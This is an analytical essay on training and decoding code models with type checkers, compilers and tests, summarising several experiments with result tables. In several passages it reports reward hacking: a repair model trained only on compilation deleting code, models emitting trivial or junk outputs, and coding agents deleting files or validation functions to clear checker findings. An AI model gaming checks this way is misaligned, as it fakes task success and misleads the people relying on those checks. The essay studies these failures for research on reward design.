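Jain and colleagues argue that compiler feedback makes a model a better programmer in general. Their main evidence is MathQA, a set of word problems with simple arithmetic solutions, where pass@1 rose from 18.2% to 18.8% for CodeGen, from 10.3% to 12.7% for CodeT5 and from 3.3% to 7.7% for GPT-2. Compiler feedback can't explain much of these gains, because nearly every program for these problems compiles. The discriminator, which rewarded resemblance to a real solution, is at least as likely a cause, and so is the extra Java. One ablation dropped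 the discriminator and used compiler feedback in supervised training, penalising the tokens linked to failed compilation. It brought CodeGen's pass@1 to 5.0%, no higher than training on the extra Java alone. Jain and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with the compiler as the only reward, so RLCF's results don't show what that reward does by itself.

### A reward from the constrainer alone

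Biagiola and colleagues gave a program a reward of 1 if the constrainer's own incremental type checker accepted it and 0 if not, without using reference solutions or tests. They wanted the model to stop writing valid programs that the constrainer forbids, such as those that call a helper function before defining it, and they chose the simplest reward that didn't favour any particular form of solution. They weren't testing whether such a reward makes a model better at programming.

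They trained the weakest and strongest of their six models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, on the tasks where the constrainer had accepted fewer than one in ten of that model's programs. These were 37 of the 159 HumanEval tasks and 90 of the 390 MBPP tasks for Gemma, and 40 and 94 for Qwen. GRPO used groups of eight programs sampled at temperature 0.5 and a KL coefficient of 0.04. To limit forgetting, the researchers trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained until convergence.

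Each model then attempted every task in both benchmarks ten times at temperature 0.1. The table gives the results in percent, with a two-by-two comparison for each model and benchmark. "Well-typed" here means that the code passed the TypeScript compiler's type check, which did not supply the reward.

| Model and benchmark | Decoding | Correct, original | Correct, trained | Well-typed, original | Well-typed, trained |
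|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | unconstrained | 35.7 | 32.8 | 91.8 | 97.9 |
| | constrained | 32.0 | 32.1 | 90.7 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | unconstrained | 50.4 | 48.5 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| | constrained | 44.9 | 46.6 | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | unconstrained | 82.3 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| | constrained | 72.3 | 77.6 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | unconstrained | 79.5 | 80.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
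| | constrained | 70.1 | 76.3 | 87.5 | 96.0 |

Type correctness rose in all eight rows. With unconstrained decoding, Gemma's functional correctness fell by 2.9 points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MBPP, while Qwen's fell by 0.3 points on HumanEval and rose by 0.6 on MBPP. The paper's text gives Gemma's fall on HumanEval as 3.7 points, but that is the gap between unconstrained and constrained decoding before training.

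Biagiola and colleagues tested whether results differed significantly between constrained and unconstrained decoding, but not whether they differed significantly before and after training. Qwen's changes after training are small enough that they could be due to chance. The ten runs repeat only the sampling, not the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

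### The trained model against the constrained one

Without constraints, the trained models wrote correct programs and well-typed programs more often than the original models did with constraints. This held for both Qwen and Gemma on both HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, 82.0% of the trained Qwen's programs were correct, compared with 72.3% of the constrained Qwen's, and 98.6% were well-typed, compared with 90.9%. On MBPP, the trained Qwen's lead in correctness was 10.0 points. The trained Gemma's lead in correctness was 0.8 points on HumanEval and 3.6 points on MBPP.

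These margins come more from the correctness lost to constraining than from any gained by training. Constraining the original models lowered functional correctness by 3.7 to 10.0 points, while training changed it by −2.9 to +0.6 points. The original model without constraints had the highest functional correctness in three of the four cases. A developer who cared only about passing tests would have done best to use Gemma without training or constraints, and would have gained almost nothing by training Qwen.

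The constrainer would also have looked better if the researchers had used it only to regenerate programs that failed to compile, as Mündler and colleagues did.

The results change a little if we measure correctness only among well-typed programs. The percentages below are calculated from the table above.

| Model and benchmark | Original, unconstrained | Original, constrained | Trained, unconstrained |
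|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 38.9 | 35.3 | 33.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 57.9 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 83.9 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 82.5 | 80.1 | 81.7 |

In every comparison, both the type-checker reward and constrained decoding lowered the share of well-typed programs that were correct. The reward lowered it slightly more than constrained decoding did for Gemma, but less for Qwen. Passing the type check is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct for the trained Gemma than for the original. If the trained Gemma's additional well-typed programs had been correct as often as the earlier ones, its HumanEval score would have risen to about 38%, but it fell to 32.8%.

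### Learning the constrainer's dialect

Biagiola and colleagues attribute Gemma's loss to a reward that favoured well-typed but incorrect solutions, like the palindrome program that ended up calling `isNaN`. They are probably right, but the reward had a more specific flaw. It gave 0 to a correct palindrome program that defined its helper function at the bottom, and 1 to a function that always returned `[0, 0]`. The TypeScript compiler accepts both, so a reward based on it would at least have given them equal scores.

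Other figures suggest that training taught the models to write in the subset of TypeScript that the constrainer accepts more than it taught them to avoid type errors. The constrainer accepted 72% of the programs that the models wrote for HumanEval without constraints before training, and 92% afterwards. On MBPP, the share rose from 73% to 88%. For Qwen, repaired type errors can't explain most of the rise, because only 1.9% of its HumanEval programs failed to compile before training. Training must mostly have led Qwen to replace valid programs with other valid programs that used fewer language features.

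Qwen made this change with almost no loss of correctness. Gemma's correctness fell, perhaps because a weak model has fewer ways to solve a task and loses more when training steers it away from its usual one. The published results aren't enough to confirm this, since they don't separate the tasks used in training from the rest. Gemma's score on HumanEval fell by 2.9 points, or between four and five of the 159 tasks. If the whole loss fell on the 37 training tasks, correctness there dropped by about 12 points.

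The overlap between training and test tasks also affects the type-correctness results. The models had practised passing the type checker on about a quarter of the test tasks, so the gain in type correctness might be smaller on new tasks. The reward couldn't have leaked solutions, because it gave no information about the right answers.

It is hard to say what a reward from the TypeScript compiler would have done. It wouldn't have penalized helper functions, but it would also have given a much weaker training signal, because about 91% of Gemma's HumanEval programs already compiled at the temperature used in training. If every attempt had that chance independently, all eight attempts would compile in nearly half of the groups, and those groups would teach the model nothing. The effect of model size is also a guess, since only two models were tested and only one was harmed.

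### When compiling is all that counts

Gemma's loss was mild compared with the result of an experiment on repairing C++. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 1.5B to fix programs that did not compile, given the code and the compiler's error message. In their full design, a 72-billion-parameter language model judged each repair. A repair earned 0.5 if the judge considered it a genuine fix that preserved what the program did, and another 0.5 if it also compiled. A repair that the judge rejected earned nothing.

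They also ran a version in which the judge's score counted for nothing and only compilation mattered.

| Training | Compiles (%) | Genuine fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Supervised, on repairs by a larger model | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| Compilation reward only | 97.0 | 0.9 |
| Judge and compilation | 81.9 | 70.8 |

The version trained on compilation alone had the best compile rate but almost never produced a genuine fix. In 96% of the cases where its repair compiled, it had simply deleted code. The judge is far from perfect. On 100 repairs assessed by five engineers, its agreement with them was 0.60, compared with 0.59 among the engineers themselves. The judge's errors might shift the genuine-fix rate by some points, but they can't account for a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%.

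The balance of the reward also mattered, though less predictably. When the judge's weight was 0.1 instead of 0.5, only 33.5% of repairs compiled and 27.6% were genuine, both lower than before training. Sun and colleagues don't explain this result. A weight of 0.9 worked about as well as 0.5.

This model may have collapsed when Gemma did not because deleting the faulty lines works on almost any C++ program and is easier to come up with than a function that returns a constant. The untrained model could probably do this already, since 14% of its repairs compiled without being genuine fixes. Sun and colleagues also used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the one that kept Gemma near its original distribution. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which factor was decisive.

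After training on the full reward, the same model scored higher on tests of ordinary programming, rising from 54.9% to 56.9% on HumanEval and from 63.8% to 64.8% on MBPP. Supervised training did about equally well. Sun and colleagues did not report these scores for the version trained on compilation alone.

A similar collapse occurred in mathematics. *FormaRL* (2025) trained models to translate mathematical problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The reward required the statement to pass Lean's syntax check and a language model to confirm that it matched the problem. Without the syntax check, the trained model copied the problem's English into its answer, which preserved the meaning but wasn't Lean. When the syntax check was the only requirement, the model soon wrote the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. The blank React pages that Yang and colleagues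 observed came from the same kind of reward.

### A checker, tests or both

Ouyang and colleagues came closest to a full comparison by training the same models with a static checker's score, with test results, or with both. Their checker was Pylint, whose score also depends on style, so it is only a rough substitute for a type checker. Their models were diffusion language models, which fill in a fully masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

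The table shows results after training on the hardest part of a dataset of Python problems. A task counted as solved only if all three of the model's attempts passed every test. LiveCodeBench has harder programming problems than HumanEval and MBPP. The combined reward also included small checks that the answer contained code and that the code had valid syntax.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
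|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| | Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| | both | 54.1 | 60.1 | 10.8 |
| Dream-Coder | tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| | Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| | both | 70.3 | 60.8 | 3.9 |

Training with Pylint alone as the reward matched or beat training with tests alone in five of six cases and was 0.1 points behind in the other. On this evidence, a reward that never runs the code can be as good as one that does. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the training problems were so hard that almost no program passed the tests, so the model had much less to learn from the test reward than from Pylint's graded score. Skipping the tests also made each round of sampling 9.4% faster.

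The large gap for DiffuCoder on HumanEval is probably misleading, though. The researchers don't report scores for the untrained models, but they trained one version of DiffuCoder with a reward that only required the answer to contain some code. Nearly every answer soon met that requirement, so this version can't have learned much and should be close to the untrained model. If its HumanEval score of 65.2% is a fair baseline, the Pylint reward raised the score by about 2 points and the test reward lowered it by 11. Most of the gap would then come from the harm done by training on tests that almost no answers pass, rather than from the benefit of static checking.

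Rewarding valid syntax alone worked much worse than using Pylint as the reward. DiffuCoder scored 7.3% on LiveCodeBench with the syntax reward and 14.0% with the reward for containing code. Pylint may be harder to satisfy with a worthless program because it also lowers the score for unused variables and unreachable code. TypeScript's type checker accepts both by default, so a reward based on it would lack this protection.

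Models trained on combined rewards did not get the advantages of each reward. Their total reward rose mainly because they satisfied the easy components, while the test component stayed low and erratic. The combinations did better when the models trained on medium-difficulty problems, where more programs passed the tests. One combination had the best LiveCodeBench score for that training set, at 16.2%.

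### An OCaml model trained on types and tests

*Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* describes how the software company nilenso used a real type checker and tests to train Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B to write OCaml, a strictly typed functional language in which the model had little ability. nilenso first tried a pass-or-fail reward, but very few programs passed and near misses scored the same as gibberish, so it switched to partial credit.

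The model's documentation, nilenso's *Qwen2.5 OCamler 1.5B Instruct*, gives the weights:

- 25% for type checking, with a partial score that depends on the number of errors;
- 10% for compilation;
- 65% for the tests, with no credit unless the program passes all of them.

A well-typed program that fails the tests receives a reward of 0.35. Training used GRPO with groups of eight, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a LoRA adapter, on about 10,000 problems that Claude helped translate into OCaml.

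On 1,000 separate problems, the trained model's programs compiled seven times in ten, up from two in ten before training. The model also solved more of the easy and medium problems, but nilenso describes the code as only "somewhat more correct". Many attempts that would have failed the type check before now compiled but failed the tests.

One of nilenso's examples shows how that can happen. The task is to write a function that turns a list of text commands into a list of exchange rates. The original model called `String.split_on_comma`, which OCaml's standard library doesn't have. The trained model called the real function, `String.split_on_char`, so its version is much more likely to compile. But it labels every rate "USD-EUR", whatever currencies the input contains.

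The trained model also wrote more recursive helper functions, even where a short standard library call would have done, and sometimes failed problems that the original model had solved in three lines. Such helpers avoid library functions whose names or types the model might get wrong, so the type-checking credit may have encouraged them. The test reward could have too, because a program with a wrong function name fails every test.

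Several runs failed before the company got this result. In one, the model filled its answers with begin and end markers written as comments. In another, it fell back on ordinary English and junk text. In a third, it exploited a bug that gave badly formatted code blocks a steady partial score. The company had to read the model's answers to find these problems, since both nonsense and a nearly correct program could score zero.

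Partial credit made learning possible, but according to nilenso, it also meant that the model often earned a reliable middling reward instead of attempting a correct solution that might fail. The company did not train a version on tests alone with the final set-up, or one on types alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain in correctness came from the type checker.

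## Can the two be combined, and what does either add to checking and retrying?

A constrainer can also run during training. The model then samples programs under the type mask, and the reward depends only on what the mask can't guarantee, such as passing the tests. The closest published experiments used the rules of a game or a grammar instead of a type system, so their results only partly apply to types.

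### Why the model has nothing to gain from the checker

In the earlier example of eight attempts at `is_int`, where the type checker supplied the whole reward, `return false` got an advantage of +0.77 and the seven real attempts averaged −0.11. Suppose instead that the model writes all eight under a sound constrainer, all eight finish, and three pass the tests. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, GRPO gives each correct program +1.29 and each of the other five, including `return false`, −0.77. The seven real attempts then average (3 × 1.29 − 4 × 0.77) / 7 ≈ +0.11.

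Adding a type-checking term to this reward would have no effect, because all eight programs type-check. Every reward would rise by the same amount, and GRPO would remove that increase when it subtracts the mean. A cast or constant that only helps a program type-check therefore gives that program no advantage over the others.

A model can still exploit the tests with well-typed code. It can hard-code the expected outputs or overwrite the function that runs the tests, as Wong and colleagues' model did. If the tests are weak, code that returns a constant may also pass.

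The mask could make training more efficient on tasks where few programs type-check, because the model learns nothing from a group that contains no correct program. Suppose 40% of a model's programs type-check and a tenth of those are correct. Without the mask, a group of eight programs has a 28% chance of containing at least one correct program. The mask raises that chance to 57% if a tenth of all programs written under it are correct.

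Test rewards could also correct a fault of constrained decoding, which is that a mask can't make the model finish a program. An expression that runs on until the token limit fails its tests, so training would make such expressions rarer.

### Masks and penalties in games

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masking invalid actions with penalising them. The agents played µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. To act, an agent must name the map position of one of its units. Usually only two positions are valid, so a random choice is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

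With the mask, an agent could choose only valid units to command or attack. Agents without it lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action, depending on the setting. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, and the table shows average points per game over four runs.

| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask removed after training | Mask ignored in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
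| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

Masking worked on every map, but penalties worked only on the smallest. On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 or more learned to avoid nearly all invalid units but harvested almost nothing. They avoided the penalty without doing the task, much as a model can satisfy a type checker by writing `return false`.

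Removing the mask after training cut the score by more than half on the two largest maps. On the 24×24 map, the agent then chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. It still did far better than the penalised agents.

In other games, agents lost all their performance without the mask. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Craftax, where some actions are valid only in rare places. One agent scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. Because the mask had filtered out invalid actions throughout training, the network had never had to distinguish situations where an action was valid from those where it wasn't.

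Training without a mask caused a different problem. Descending is valid only on a staircase, so the agent kept failing at it elsewhere and learned to avoid it everywhere. Within 50 million frames, its probability of descending when on a staircase fell from 1/43 to below 1/10,000. It eventually recovered and scored 43.9. Zabounidis and colleagues got almost the same score, 43.2, from an agent that trained with the mask and also learned to predict which actions were valid. Its predictions then replaced the mask.

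A type-checker reward could similarly discourage useful code if a construct often fails to type-check but is sometimes necessary. This may have happened with nilenso's OCaml model, which wrote its own recursive helpers where a library call would have worked.

### Where the comparison with code breaks down

Penalties failed on large maps because an untrained agent almost never found a valid action that earned a point. A code model starts out far more capable. Even Gemma 2 2B wrote well-typed programs for HumanEval in 83% of attempts at temperature 1, so it would have plenty of successes to learn from. Masking should have a large advantage over a penalty only when nearly all of a model's programs fail the type check, as might happen when a weak model writes Rust.

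The game's rules also determine exactly which units can act, whereas the TypeScript constrainer rejected 23% of the programs that compiled. An invalid move in µRTS has no effect, but an ill-typed TypeScript program may run and pass every test.

A game agent also gets a new set of options on the turn after a poor but valid move. A code model must keep every token it has written, so a valid beginning such as `is` can commit it to `isNaN`.

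### Which probabilities the update should use

When the model samples under a mask, the training software can compute the update from the masked probabilities or from the model's original ones. In the earlier `parseInt(num` example, the model gives `, 10)` a probability of 90%, and blocking it raises `.toString()` from 8% to 80% and ` as any` from 2% to 20%. Suppose the model draws `.toString()` and the program gets an advantage of +1. The table shows the change to each option's score before multiplying by the learning rate.

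| Continuation | Masked probabilities | Original probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| `, 10)` | 0 | −0.90 |
| `.toString()` | +0.20 | +0.92 |
| ` as any` | −0.20 | −0.02 |

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked version is the correct gradient for the distribution that produced the sample. However, this gradient does not change the score of `, 10)`, so a model can come to rely on the mask. In this simple case, the model learns to prefer `.toString()` to the cast, but would still usually write `, 10)` without the mask.

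Using the original probabilities lowers the score of `, 10)` only when the advantage is positive. When the advantage is negative, as for a well-typed program that fails its tests, the update raises that score by 0.90, although the model never generated `, 10)`. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so these changes roughly cancel if all eight programs pass through this point.

A second error can occur because PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability at sampling time. If the software recorded 80% with the mask and now computes 8% without it, the ratio is 0.1 even though the model has not changed. In µRTS, agents trained without the mask in the update still scored well, but their policy changed much more from one update to the next. On the largest map, they took 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% when the update included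 the mask.

Training could reduce the model's dependence on the mask by sampling some programs in each group without it and rewarding them only if they pass both the type check and the tests. The model would then learn from its own type errors, and a program like `return false`, which type-checks but fails the tests, would still get no reward. Each program's update would have to use the probabilities it was sampled with, masked or unmasked.

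### GrammarRL, a test with grammars

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, trained language models under a mask, but the mask enforced grammars, not types. None of their tasks involved code, and they name programming languages as future work. The tasks were:

- translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language;
- assigning scientific abstracts to a field and subfield;
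- extracting the names of people, organisations and places from sentences.

For each input, the model writes three answers by sampling under the grammar and a fourth by beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable. All four are valid, so validity can't distinguish them. There are no tests or reference answers either. The reward comes from a frozen copy of the original model:

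r = 0.5 × direct / σ_direct + 0.5 × reverse / σ_reverse.

The direct score is the average log probability of the answer's tokens given the input. The reverse score is the average log probability of the input's tokens given the answer, so it favours answers that preserve information. Dividing by the σ's puts the two on a similar scale. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other three. A KL term with a coefficient of 0.02 keeps the model near the frozen copy.

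The table shows scores out of 100 before and after training. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and F1 combines precision with completeness. The model always chose the most probable token that the grammar allowed.

| Llama model | Glosses (BLEU) | Abstracts (F1) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 34.2 → 57.0 | 38.4 → 39.4 | 43.5 → 57.8 |
| 3B | 62.8 → 68.6 | 44.2 → 49.2 | 68.1 → 81.2 |
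| 8B | 61.1 → 75.4 | 47.8 → 56.0 | 75.2 → 78.7 |

The average gain was 9.8 points. On names, the untrained models did slightly better still with beam search, which takes about three times as much computation per answer.

In one example, much like the `isNaN` problem, the untrained model started a gloss with `THE`, its most likely first token. The grammar then allowed only glosses beginning with those letters, so the model had to finish `THEREFORE-DESC`, which made no sense there. After training, it avoided this start. A reward for the whole answer can make a bad first token less likely even when the token is valid, which a mask can't do because it blocks only invalid tokens.

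The remaining reward could also be exploited. When Tuccio and colleagues trained the 1B model with only the direct score, it left empty 23.7% of the name fields that should have had an entry, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid, like an empty body in a `void` function. Giving the reverse score a quarter of the weight lowered the rate to 7.9%.

They computed the updates from the original probabilities, because masking can make a very unlikely answer look likely. Their ablations don't test this choice. They also applied the grammar in every evaluation, so the results don't show whether the models came to depend on it.

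### How blind spots can become habits

If training uses an incomplete constrainer, the programs it rejects never appear in a group, so they can't be rewarded for passing the tests. This would exclude the palindrome solution that defines `isPalindrome` at the bottom. The version that calls `isNaN` would fail its tests, though, so the model could learn to write the check inside the loop instead of beginning with `is`.

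Correctness under the mask would probably recover this way, but the model would also learn to write a narrower form of TypeScript. The models that Biagiola and colleagues trained on the constrainer's verdict moved toward narrower code even without a mask. This may not matter for short functions, but in a real project it would be a serious handicap to avoid classes and imports, which the constrainer doesn't support. The habit could also persist after the developer turned the mask off. Tuccio and colleagues point out that changing the grammar means retraining the model, and the same would apply to improving the constrainer.

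### Compiling and trying again

An alternative to constrained decoding is to let the model write freely, run the real compiler, and retry if it reports an error. For short programs, this adds little work. If every HumanEval task had Gemma 2 2B's average compile rate of 83%, the model would need an average of 1.2 attempts per well-typed program. That is 20% more work than a single attempt, whereas constraining the whole program took 39% longer on average. For Qwen2.5 32B, with a compile rate of 98%, retries would add 2%. These estimates somewhat understate the work of retrying, because a model may repeat the same error many times on a hard task.

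Repair gives the model its failed program and the error message. The model may then delete the faulty code, so repair, unlike retrying, can change the relative frequencies of well-typed programs. But it can also fix an error whose cause is several lines earlier.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested both repair and constrained decoding on Python tasks that require libraries. The constraint was a grammar of valid library calls, built automatically from documentation, so it didn't check types. For repair, OpenAI's o3-mini received the faulty program, with or without a report from the type checker Pyright. The table shows pass@1.

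| Benchmark and model | Unconstrained | Grammar constraint | Repair with Pyright | Repair without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, Gemma 2 2B | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| DS-1000, Qwen3 8B | 34.2 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 36.1 |
| ODEX, Gemma 2 2B | 23.5 | 20.8 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| ODEX, Qwen3 8B | 33.2 | 28.3 | 35.8 | 39.5 |
| BigCodeBench, Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 11.5 | 13.9 | 20.0 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3 8B | 40.9 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 44.9 |

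Repair did best in every comparison, but it had two advantages. The repair model, o3-mini, is stronger than the models that wrote the programs, and it worked only on programs that had produced an error when run. The type checker doesn't seem to explain repair's lead, since repair did better without the checker's report. A likely reason is that Pyright missed many of the errors. On BigCodeBench, it found between 16% and 41% of them, depending on the model. Constrained decoding lowered pass@1 in six of nine comparisons and raised the average time per request from 22.3 to 34.8 seconds.

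A compiler for a strict language finds many more errors. In the Rust experiments by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, feedback on finished files accounted for most of the drop in compilation failures, and checking the code as the model wrote it accounted for a smaller part.

### Coding agents and checker feedback

Agents that work on whole projects already use this loop. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a system from Huawei that filters a language server's diagnostics after each edit and adds them to the model's next input. The whole system solved 82.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, but this score doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnostics.

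Feedback can make a large difference when an agent can't work out the rule from the code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and asked Claude Code to repair them. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as which part of the code may import which, so this was not a test of type checking. With findings from a commercial checker that Wynter's company sells, the share of runs with a working repair (one that compiled and kept the feature) rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1.

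Even without training on the checker's verdict, the agents also exploited it, often clearing a finding by deleting the file that the pull request had added. The checker had an option to report such deletions, and the table shows how many of 125 runs removed the feature with that option off and on.

| Model | Deletion report off | Deletion report on |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 2 |
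| Fable 5.1 | 17 | 0 |

Some agents got around the report by deleting a validation function and leaving the rest of the file in place. A type checker in a repair loop has the same weakness, because deleted code has no type errors.

Incomplete feedback also misled the smallest model, Haiku. In one pull request, four calls lacked a new argument, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, though it repaired all four every time it worked without the checker. A compiler normally lists every such call if it checks the whole project.

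Wynter gave the agents no compilers. Among the repairs that had removed the defect and kept the added files, 34 of 263 in Rust and 16 of 305 in C++ failed to compile, while all 30 in TypeScript compiled. The TypeScript sample is small and the changes were simple, but the result suggests that constrained decoding would prevent few compilation errors in TypeScript written by recent models.

Type errors may also be the easy part of a large change. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a redesign that changed 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines. Fixing the leftover syntax, typing and unit-test errors took one session of less than an hour. Checking the code against the written design took 17 further rounds and led to 116 corrections.

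Language servers also help agents find their way around a project, but not with every task. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026), a small study, compared them with plain text search. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to a function, about a quarter of the text-search results were wrong. Using the language server eliminated these false matches but didn't help the model find more of the true calls. Text search did better at renaming functions across files, because names also occur in comments and strings, which a language server's list of references leaves out. Running a type checker afterwards would catch a missed call but not an outdated comment.

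### What each method requires

| | Type-constrained decoding | Type-checker reward | Compile and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | control over each token | ability to train it | text only |
| Languages | those with a constrainer | any with a type checker | any with a type checker |
| Main cost | 39–52% more time in TypeScript | a training run | extra attempts after errors |
| Whole projects | not with the TypeScript tool | if training includes them | yes |

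Checking is much easier to extend to new programming languages than constrained decoding. *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a system that translates whole projects between languages, gives its agents diagnostics from language servers for six languages, and supporting another only requires installing its server. For constrained decoding, developers have to build a constrainer for each language. Combining a mask with reinforcement learning requires control over sampling and the ability to train the model.

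Type-constrained decoding improves most on checking and retrying when a developer runs a small model locally and the model makes many type errors. It can prevent an error before the model builds on it, which saves time in long programs where a fresh attempt would probably fail too. A type-checker reward makes sense if the model will write enough programs for the savings on retries to exceed the cost of training. Developers would still need to compile the result either way, because constrained decoding can hit a time limit and a trained model can still make type errors.
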